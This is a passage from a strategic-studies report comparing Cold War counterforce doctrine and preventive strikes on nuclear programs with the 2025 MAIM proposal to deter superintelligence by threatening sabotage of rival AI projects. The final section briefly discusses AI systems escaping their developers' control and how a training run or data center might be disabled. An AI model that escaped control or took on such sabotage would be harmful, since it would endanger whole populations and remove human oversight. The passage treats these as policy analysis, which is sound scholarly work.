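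For the time being, however, the commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of its reasoning, because the 100 Minuteman missiles they replaced carried 300 warheads, so an attacker using 200 warheads on those silos could now destroy 1,000 instead of 300. The commission defended the choice by arguing that the Soviets could threaten hardened American targets while the United States could not reply in kind, that canceling the missile would signal weak resolve, and that Moscow would not bargain over its large missiles if the United States gave up its only new one. It also argued that 1,000 accurate warheads would not endanger stability because they were too few to threaten all the Soviet silos. But at two warheads per silo they could still attack 500, and the commission had also endorsed an accurate new submarine missile.

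*The Politics of Saving the MX*, a 1983 commentary, offered the simpler explanation that this panel was mainly looking for a political compromise to preserve a weapon to which Reagan was committed, whereas earlier panels had looked for a technical solution to missile vulnerability. Reagan endorsed the recommendations on April 19, according to the State Department. Congress remained reluctant, and he later had to argue in *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile* that stopping would show a lack of resolve. The Air Force eventually deployed 50 of the missiles in the silos whose vulnerability had prompted the search for a solution.

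## Damage-limitation postures since 1980 and how rivals reacted

Carter decided what missiles like the MX were for while the Air Force was still looking for somewhere to base it. On July 25, 1980, he signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which aimed most of the first American retaliation at Soviet forces and the systems that controlled them. In October 1981, Reagan replaced it with National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13), which kept the approach in blunter terms. Wohlstetter and Schelling's theory predicts that a rival facing such a policy will look harder for signs of an attack, accept weaker evidence that one has begun, prepare to launch sooner and, in a bad enough crisis, strike first. Soviet behavior in the early 1980s is the closest thing to a test of that prediction.

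### Carter's and Reagan's directives

In *Nuclear Employment PD* (May 1980), Odom and Welch sent Brzezinski the final draft of Carter's directive, which called for forces able to fight well enough that Soviet leaders could not achieve their war aims. Odom hoped to replace fixed plans with a method officials called "look-shoot-look," in which commanders would find a target with satellites and other sensors, strike it, and check the damage before choosing the next. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) describes the war Odom had in mind, in which leaders would realize they had few weapons to waste and might spend days or weeks searching for worthwhile targets. In one exercise, Harold Brown had already used strategic weapons to pursue troops in Eastern Europe and Korea.

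The White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, as Reagan's directive was titled, added a ranking of targets and a more ambitious war aim.

| | PD-59 (1980) | NSDD-13 (1981) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim if deterrence fails | Deny the Soviets their war aims and end the war on acceptable terms | "Prevail," and end the war early on favorable terms |
| Main targets | Nuclear forces, command systems, other forces and war industry, unranked | Nuclear forces and their command systems first, national leaders second, then other forces, war industry and the wider economy |
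| Attacks on political leaders | Options for a prompt attack or a long delay | High priority for weapons, but with options to delay |
| Launching missiles on warning | Not relied on, but planners would prepare the option | Not relied on, but the Soviets should be unsure of that |

The delay in attacking Soviet leaders had the same purpose as McNamara's reserve. It would leave them with something to lose and keep someone alive to order a ceasefire. But Soviet leaders could see only the American weapons and the leaked accounts of the policy. After newspapers reported the existence of PD-59 in August 1980, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left to end the war if American warheads had destroyed the Soviet command centers. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading adviser on Soviet affairs, warned that the reported emphasis on leaders and command systems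 could "only increase Soviet perceptions of vulnerability." He had to rely on press reports because the White House had not shown his department the directive.

A 1978 Pentagon review had concluded that the Soviets had a concept of victory in nuclear war, so the United States had to deny them any hope of military success. Shulman also questioned this premise, replying that a Soviet analyst who read American military writing could easily conclude that the United States had such a concept too. Later evidence supports him. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, a general recalled a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of industry. The general remembered that Brezhnev trembled when an officer asked him to push a button, and that he asked his defense minister whether this was definitely an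 exercise.

Three weapons made the doctrine credible to Moscow. The MX and the Trident II, a new submarine missile, were accurate enough to threaten silos and command bunkers. The Pershing II, a shorter-range missile bound for West Germany, would arrive much sooner than anything fired from the United States. The commander of Soviet missile defenses called the new weapons in Europe a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple." In March 1983 Reagan added the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop defenses against ballistic missiles. Podvig (2013) writes that Soviet leaders immediately accused him of seeking a first-strike capability. Kent and Thaler's later warning about nationwide defenses gives that fear some support.

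Soviet leaders in 1983 feared a nuclear balance they expected to face later, as almost none of these American systems were in service yet. The first Pershing IIs reached West Germany at the end of that year, the MX entered service in 1986 and the Trident II in 1990. The United States never built a nationwide missile shield.

### Watching for an attack

The KGB responded with Project RYaN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack." Its officers were to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike. Some signs were obvious, such as extra maintenance on missiles. Less obvious ones included full parking lots at government buildings, officials leaving dinner parties all at once, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to evacuate their collections.

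Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that KGB posts abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it, and that these reports reinforced fears in Moscow. A computer model was supposed to weigh the evidence. It had 40,000 weighted factors and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power, according to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015).

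The historian Simon Miles thinks RYaN was much less important. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he drew on East German and Czechoslovak archives and found a research project run by a KGB institute rather than by one of the agency's operational branches. Instructions reached some foreign posts only in February 1983. A month before the exercise at the center of the war scare, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart that the fundamental decisions about the project had not yet been made. Officials did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986. One senior party official distrusted the whole idea because, he said, American computers kept mistaking flocks of geese for Soviet missiles.

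RYaN is good evidence that Soviet leaders wanted better warning, as the theory predicts, but poor evidence that they expected an attack. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the East German security chief that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting, which is almost exactly the plan Nitze had attributed to the Soviets.

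### Preparing to launch sooner

Podvig (1994) notes that launch on warning, or firing missiles before the enemy's warheads land, had long been part of both superpowers' strategies. He argues that early warning made the balance more stable because if each side could launch its missiles in time, neither could expect to destroy the other's in their silos by attacking first. In the earlier notation, launch on warning keeps L1 high. But it requires leaders to decide within minutes, based on radar and satellite data. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) counts thousands of warheads on alert and ready for use at short notice at the Soviet arsenal's peak.

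The United States also moved toward launch on warning. Odom and Welch thought the option was "operationally a very dangerous thing" and did not want it in PD-59, but Brown insisted on including it.

Pershing II raised a further problem for Moscow, because a strike on the capital might kill everyone who could order retaliation. The Soviet Union answered with a backup command system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Leaders could activate it in a crisis. If it then lost contact with the central command and sensors confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, a small crew in a protected bunker could launch rockets that, as they flew, would transmit firing orders to the missile force.

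Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait, because a general secretary who trusted that retaliation would follow his death did not have to act on the first ambiguous radar track. A false alarm alone could not trigger the system, because it required explosions on the ground. Secrecy weakened it as a deterrent, since Americans who did not know about it could still think that killing the leadership would prevent retaliation.

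A later rule is more worrying. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Russian doctrine specifically allows a nuclear first strike if an enemy attacks key parts of Russia's early warning or command systems, but an American commander might regard such an attack as a limited step in a conventional war.

Schelling's model also predicts that frightened leaders will tell their operators to demand less proof of an attack. The best-known false alarm of the period doesn't fit that prediction. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system only a year old reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the report false, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. Miles argues that commanders who expected an attack would have challenged him. One officer's decision doesn't show how the whole system would have behaved,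 but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Soviet forces were looking for a reason to fire.

### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced moving from conventional to nuclear war. Relations were already bad. On September 1 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Parts of that fall's exercises could look like real preparations for war. A radio-silent airlift of 170 flights brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe, staffs tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

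Some Soviet forces went on alert. A State Department history reprints a memorandum about the alert by Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe. On November 2, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany received orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied throughout East Germany, it involved at least 108 aircraft. A report that reached Perroots a month later said that a second Soviet air force had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons." During the exercise, his commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American aircraft in response, and Perroots advised him to wait and watch. Perroots later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known then what he learned afterward.

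In 1984, American intelligence analysts dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. Perroots disagreed, and his complaint on retiring led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, to reopen the question. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. In its 1990 report, made public in 2015, it concluded that Washington might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger." It cited at least 36 Soviet intelligence flights, helicopters carrying nuclear weapons to the units that would use them, and a halt to all other military flying from November 4 to 10, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. The board thought at least part of the Soviet military was preparing to strike first or retaliate, in case NATO was using the exercise to disguise a real attack. After the State Department published its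 documents, Kaplan (2021) wrote in Slate that the superpowers had come closer to war than historians knew.

Miles and several other historians who used Eastern archives reached the opposite conclusion. East German intelligence knew the scenario in advance, including NATO's simulated use of nuclear weapons, and told East German leaders that the scenario did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognize a real order. Soviet doctrine required the Politburo's involvement in any preemptive strike, but Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came before it. The Politburo's meetings on November 15 and 24 dealt mostly with domestic business.

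Miles also traces most claims of a near war to Gordievsky, who recalled a telegram reporting an alert at American bases. No one has found the telegram in the archives.

Miles's argument about the timing of the Warsaw Pact alert is weaker. He writes that the alert ended on November 9, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase, when leaders who feared a disguised attack would have been most on guard. But the halt in flying that the board described lasted until November 10. The Soviet records that could settle the matter are still closed, and the State Department's historians say the reasons for the Soviet reaction remain "unclear."

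The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because much of the board's evidence concerns air units and much of Miles's concerns the leaders who would have ordered a war. Local commanders can load aircraft as a precaution, or to show NATO that they are ready, even when their political leaders are not afraid. The strongest argument that the episode was dangerous is that the United States might have answered the Soviet alert with its own, which Perroots prevented without knowing how much was at stake.

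Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the White House staff, gave the most useful assessment of Soviet fears in January 1984. He judged that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate war but were very nervous about a decisive shift in military power five to ten years ahead. Such a fear is a motive for preventive attack rather than preemptive attack. It was evidently not strong enough to make Soviet leaders strike, since they chose to build mobile missiles and negotiate.

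### Whether damage limitation has become possible

American doctrine changed little after the Soviet Union collapsed. A government audit cited by the National Security Archive found that the process for writing targeting guidance had stayed virtually the same since 1991. In 2013 the Defense Department said publicly that the United States would maintain "significant counterforce capabilities" and would not rely on countervalue targeting. Guidance that President Biden approved in 2024 told planners to prepare to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time.

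Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that greater accuracy and better sensors were undermining the two main ways of protecting a nuclear force, hardening it and hiding it. In the earlier silo calculation, cutting the CEP from 250 meters to 100 reduces the number of surviving silos from 287 to 41, which shows how accuracy undermines hardening. Perfect accuracy would still leave 40, so nearly all of the 41 survive because the warheads aimed at them fail to work. Submarines and mobile missiles depend on staying hidden, so their safety depends on how well an enemy can track them, and AI may make tracking easier.

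Kroenig concludes from his argument about crises that the United States should keep its nuclear advantage. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter reached the opposite conclusion about China in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016). They argued that China could preserve its ability to retaliate as its force grew, and that American efforts to prevent this would bring little benefit while increasing the pressure to escalate in a crisis. Suppose an American strike could destroy 95 percent of China's warheads. A force of 100 would have 5 left, and a force of 600 would have 30. To leave only 5 of the 600, the United States would have to destroy more than 99 percent. Kroenig can answer that losing 5 cities is better than losing 30, but on Jervis's view no president would willingly accept either.

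China has since built hundreds of missile silos, and the Pentagon reports that China is developing the ability to launch on warning. Fear of American counterforce could explain these changes, but so could a desire for more power over China's neighbors.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, although Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. Either country can now legally put more warheads on the missiles it already has. The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman missiles with one warhead each, so an attacker who aimed two warheads at every silo would use 800 to destroy 400. If each missile carried three, the same 800 would destroy 1,200, which would undo the Scowcroft commission's effort to make each target less valuable.

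Since 1980, governments facing American counterforce have sought earlier warning and prepared to launch faster, and China has greatly enlarged its force, but none has struck first. This is consistent with both Schelling's view and his critics', because a first strike was never likely to spare the attacker from retaliation. The Soviet Union could not have escaped it in 1983, when the United States had thousands of warheads at sea. A government considering an attack on a rival that has no nuclear weapons yet does not face the same risk of nuclear retaliation from its target.

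## Attacks on nuclear programs before they produced weapons

Governments have several times attacked a rival's nuclear program, or planned to, before it had produced a bomb. These cases may be a closer precedent for attacks on AI projects than targeting missile silos, because an AI project is also unfinished and its rivals mainly fear what it will produce later. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, two advocates of MAIM, have drawn a comparison with Iran.

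A program cannot attack with a weapon it has not built, so p in the earlier notation is zero and only the preventive motive remains. The attacker then does better to strike whenever L1 is smaller than W, the loss from waiting. L1 now consists of conventional retaliation, diplomatic damage and whatever danger remains if the target rebuilds. The target has no nuclear weapons to lose, so it faces none of the use-or-lose pressure that worried Wohlstetter. But the attacker must act before the first bombs exist. If the target is a reactor, it must act even sooner, before the reactor starts running, because bombing a running reactor can scatter radioactive material.

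### China, 1963–1964

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs from declassified documents how seriously his administration considered using force to prevent one.

American intelligence on China's nuclear program came mostly from satellites and from U-2 spy planes that Taiwanese pilots flew over the mainland. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had for their first bombs. They mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, partly because it resembled a French one. They also underrated the plant at Lanzhou, which enriched uranium by raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Officials thought Lanzhou had room for about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages it needed, when it was only months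 from producing enough uranium for a bomb. On October 15, 1964, the CIA's scientists predicted a test within six to eight months. China tested a bomb the next day, and the debris showed that it contained uranium, so a raid on Baotou alone would have missed Lanzhou, the most important plant.

In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China, including a blockade, sabotage by forces from Taiwan, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. By December they had a plan to bomb China's nuclear plants with conventional weapons, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the plants. Kennedy also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men that far inland without being shot down.

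In April 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed the first detailed civilian study of an attack on China's nuclear plants. He estimated that destroying the known plants would delay the program by perhaps four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground and strengthen its air defenses, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. He also doubted that the threat justified these risks, because he expected China to be careful with a small force that the United States could destroy. Wohlstetter had concluded nearly the opposite about vulnerable missiles in Europe.

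George Rathjens, an arms control official, replied that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China. He also thought Johnson had given too little weight to the effect on other countries. Johnson did recognize that effect, writing in a memorandum published in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) that eliminating China's capability would greatly reduce India's immediate incentive to build a bomb. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, so restraint toward China did have this drawback.

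The Joint Chiefs thought that Soviet cooperation might decide whether China gave in or escalated. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. The Soviet ambassador was equally unhelpful in September 1964. By then Lyndon Johnson was president. He faced an election and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. On September 15 he accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China's test go ahead rather than attack without provocation. The advisers left open the option of bombing the plants if war broke out for another reason.

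Burr and Richelson write that an attack on China's nuclear program would "undoubtedly" have done far more harm than good. Nobody can be that certain of what an attack would have done, but China's conduct after 1964 was much closer to Robert Johnson's forecast than to Kennedy's.

### Osirak, 1981

Iraq was a weaker target than China. In 1975 it arranged to buy a research reactor from France, and Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Israeli agents tried to stop the project in 1979 by setting off explosions at a French plant, which damaged the reactor cores before France could deliver them, according to political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. In the fall of 1980, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*, Israeli military intelligence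 reported that the reactor would start operating between July and November 1981. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

The delay depends first on how quickly the reactor could have made plutonium. The estimates Reiter collected differ widely. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so where an estimate gives only annual output, the last column of the table shows how long the reactor would take to make that much.

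| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make enough for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | about 8 kg | about 8 months |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | about 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| An official at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | not given | 4 years |
| CIA | about 1 kg | 5 years |
| US Congressional Research Service | not given | 10 to 30 years |

Iraq would also have had to hide the work. French technicians were at the site continuously, and Reiter notes that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. France supplied the fuel and could have cut off the supply. Roger Richter, a former official of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, was among those who doubted these safeguards. Iraq had shut inspectors out for several months in 1980, saying an Iranian air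 raid had made the building unsafe. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Reiter concludes that it caused no substantial delay and may have sped up the program. Reiter's conclusion is better supported, because Barak's figure assumes that the reactor could have been used to produce bombs while its French suppliers were watching.

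The evidence about Iraq's response to the attack is stronger. Using new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. The Arms Control Association, citing her interviews with Iraqi scientists, describes the earlier effort as adrift. According to Reiter, Saddam had ordered his scientists in 1979 to build a bomb, but that order does not show that an organized program existed. After the raid, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, a slower and more difficult route that inspectors could not easily monitor. Braut-Hegghammer judges that by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

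By contrast, Israeli specialists were convinced in 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, that without the raid Iraq would already have made enough plutonium at Osirak for weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, accepted that the raid only set Iraq back, but thought the delay was just long enough, because the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program. His argument credits the raid with a benefit that depended on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which Israel could not have planned on. Without the war, Iraq's secret program might well have succeeded.

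A delay can therefore be worth less than it seems. Suppose a rival is five years from a bomb that would do the attacker 4 units of harm a year for the rest of a 20-year period, or 60 in total. If the rival has a 40 percent chance of finishing the bomb, the expected harm is 24. A strike that delays the bomb by five years cuts the possible harm to 40. But if the strike also makes the rival more determined and raises its chance of success to 70 percent, the expected harm is 28, which leaves the attacker worse off even if the strike itself did it no harm. At a 60 percent chance of success, the expected harm would be the same with or without the strike.

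Israel faced few consequences for the attack itself. The UN Security Council condemned it, but Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate militarily, as The National Interest's *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* points out.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, published by the Belfer Center, argues that attacks are more likely to work early in a nuclear program. A country at that stage may decide that rebuilding costs too much, or fail to find another supplier. One that already knows how to make bomb fuel can recover faster, and its scientists and officials have more reason to persist. Syria fits the early-stage case. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007, and Syria did not retaliate openly and is not known to have rebuilt it. In 2011 Braut-Hegghammer expected the opposite in Iran, which could enrich uranium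 but whose leaders did not seem to have agreed to build a bomb. She warned that an attack could speed up that agreement.

### Stuxnet

Robert Johnson had considered covert action the most politically feasible option against China, provided that the United States could hide its role. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, was a covert attack. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. It targeted Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes.

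The Stuxnet worm changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing their operators normal readings. It infected other machines but attacked only controllers arranged like those at Natanz, which shows that its designers had unusually precise intelligence about the plant. Iran took about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges out of service in late 2009 or early 2010, and outside analysts have linked most of these losses to the worm.

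American officials later claimed that Stuxnet had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Independent analysts who followed the IAEA's figures found a much shorter delay, which is the safer estimate because Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges within months and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran's clearest response was to build up its own ability to attack computers. American officials blamed it for attacks in 2012 on US banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco, though these may also have been a response to sanctions. Iran also began enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. The threat of bombing explains that location better than Stuxnet does, since Iran had started building the plant before anyone discovered the worm.

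### Iran, 2025–2026

Before June 2025, outsiders knew a great deal about Iran's nuclear material and much less about its leaders' intentions. IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily, according to the Arabic-language Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Worried About an Enrichment Facility of Unknown Location in Isfahan* (2026). The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In March 2025, the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel claimed that Iran was close to building one, and Iran has always denied wanting one.

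Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, hitting nuclear sites and killing scientists. The United States joined later, using 30,000-pound bombs against the deepest plants. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran retaliated by firing hundreds of missiles at Israel. It also fired at an American air base in Qatar, after giving notice.

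Estimates of how long the attack delayed Iran's nuclear program differed. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was closer to two years. Neither estimate is independent, since both came from the US Defense Department. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said soon after the attack that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

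The main difficulty is the uranium that Iran had already enriched. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, says that the agency and Western governments believed most of the 60 percent material was still intact. Much of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan that appear to have survived the bombing. By the standard measure, enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The bombs destroyed the plants but probably left most of this uranium, so a small hidden plant might be enough to finish enriching it. An attack on data centers could leave a similar problem, because surviving copies of the model weights would preserve the results of training.

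Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

After the June war, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and then allowed visits only to undamaged sites. European governments responded by reimposing UN sanctions. By November 2025, the agency could no longer verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, 2025). On February 27, 2026, the agency reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again the next day, which suggests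 they did not regard the first campaign as a lasting solution. The new attacks hit nuclear facilities again, and Iran's retaliation extended to data centers.

Nobody has published a reliable independent estimate of how much further the 2026 attacks set Iran back, and the IAEA cannot inspect the damage. The agency reported in November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Iran told the agency it could not discuss restarting inspections while the American president was threatening to attack Iranian nuclear sites. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that no talks on limiting the program have begun since the war started.

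It remains disputed whether the highly enriched uranium is still at Isfahan. Grossi called this the "widespread impression" in June 2026, but no inspector has confirmed it. It is also disputed whether the attacks have made an Iranian bomb less likely. Iran has less enrichment equipment than before, but it may have a stronger motive to build a bomb, and outsiders are much less likely to notice if it does. Braut-Hegghammer's warning that attacks push programs out of sight has held up well. No public evidence so far supports her other warning, that an attack could speed up an Iranian bomb, but the loss of inspections has made such evidence harder to find.

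### Why China was left alone

Governments rarely attack nuclear programs, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which also covers attacks they considered and rejected. Most of the programs they did attack belonged to much weaker countries. Iraq was already fighting another war, and Syria had little hope of winning a war against Israel. Iran could do more damage, but it could not stop the United States and Israel from bombing it twice within a year.

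In 1964 the United States was far stronger than China, but China was a much harder target than any of these. It had a huge army, which had fought the Americans in Korea, and it could threaten Taiwan and nearby American bases. The United States also could not be sure what the Soviet Union would do. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor but chose to negotiate, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

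Attackers choose targets that they expect to be unable to retaliate strongly, so the mild retaliation after Osirak is poor evidence of what would follow an attack on a major power. China's case is better evidence, but it shows only that American leaders expected the consequences of an attack to be too severe, and their judgment was never tested. An attack on an AI project in the United States or China would carry a further risk because both countries, unlike the targets in these cases, already have nuclear weapons.

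## The 2025 proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argued that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it produce superintelligence. They wanted states to use this threat of sabotage as a form of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which prepared training data for AI developers. Their strategy also covered keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with other states, but the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr calls MAIM its linchpin in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

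### Why a rival's success would look intolerable

The argument begins with a government watching a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it gains a vast supply of superhuman scientists and engineers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja give missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons as examples of what this workforce could produce. They worry less about any one weapon than about the rival's ability to keep inventing new ones faster than anyone else, perhaps until it could escape nuclear retaliation. If the rival loses control, every other country is in danger too, including its allies.

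The watching government's survival is threatened whether the rival dominates it or the system escapes control, so it does not have to know which is more likely. Suppose it puts its loss at 80 if the rival dominates it and 100 if the system escapes. The expected loss from waiting is 82 with a 10 percent chance of escape and 98 with a 90 percent chance. In the earlier notation, W is very high either way. Promises of peaceful use would not lower W much, since Russia, for example, would not stake its survival on an American assurance.

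Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a rival only a few months ahead could be a threat, because its lead could grow suddenly through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems conduct research fully autonomously and design their successors. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has discussed doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, six months of recursion would turn a six-month lead into a five-year one if the other side continued at its old pace. Nobody knows whether research would speed up that much, but Hendrycks and Khoja think governments cannot base their security on the hope that the leading AI companies are wrong.

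The argument also depends on AI projects being easy to disable. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A maiming attack, meaning any attack intended to disable a rival's AI project, could therefore range from quietly corrupting a training run to bombing a data center. Protecting a project against all such attacks would take time and money that its owner would rather spend on the race.

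States thus have both a motive and the means for sabotage. Their intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, and their cyber forces prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. Hendrycks and his colleagues therefore expect states to behave this way whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and they call it the default condition. To make that condition less dangerous, they recommend that states discuss which activities they would not tolerate, agree on ways to verify what the other side is doing, and lay out an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses that leaves room to stop.

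### Where MAIM sits in nuclear terms

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, or MAD, but works in nearly the opposite way. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that MAD is built around retaliation while MAIM "represents AI preemption," and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

| Threat | What the attacker hits | When | What must stay vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
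| Assured destruction | Cities and industry | After an enemy attack | Both sides' cities |
| Counterforce first strike | Weapons and command systems | Before the enemy can use them | The enemy's nuclear forces |
| Attack on a nuclear program | Reactors and enrichment plants | Before the first bomb | The program's plants |
| MAIM | Chips, data centers, power supply, model weights | Before superintelligence | Both sides' AI projects |

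MAIM is a counterforce-type threat because it targets a capability and is useful only if it destroys or disables that capability in time. Its timing is closest to that of the Osirak raid. In this report's terms, a maiming attack would usually be preventive, not preemptive, although Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemptive. They expect states to act when a rival's project looks like an imminent threat, but the rival could be about to gain power without being about to attack, and it might attack much later or never.

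A counterforce first strike on missile silos lowers L1, the attacker's expected loss from striking first, by destroying weapons the victim could use to retaliate. A maiming attack on China or the United States would destroy data centers but leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact. It therefore wouldn't lower L1, which would depend on how angry or frightened the victim's leaders were. That gives the attacker more reason to hesitate, but it also makes the threat of an attack harder to believe.

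Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." He argues that the superpowers stayed at peace because neither could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM would have both sides constantly threatening to strike first. He acknowledges that both superpowers toyed with first-strike weapons, but thinks their senior leaders always understood that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

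He is right about the theory, but American war plans kept their preemptive options even after McNamara adopted assured destruction. Those options gave Soviet officers reason to fear an attack, so this history does not support the case for MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not test MAIM against the assumptions behind MAD, such as rational leaders and a secure second strike. They say the parallel was a teaching device, and that the case for MAIM depends on features of AI. They also set MAIM the more modest goal of holding off a destabilizing race for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. This defense is reasonable, but if MAIM works by a different mechanism, the long absence of nuclear war is not evidence that it will succeed.

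### Whether a lead would be decisive

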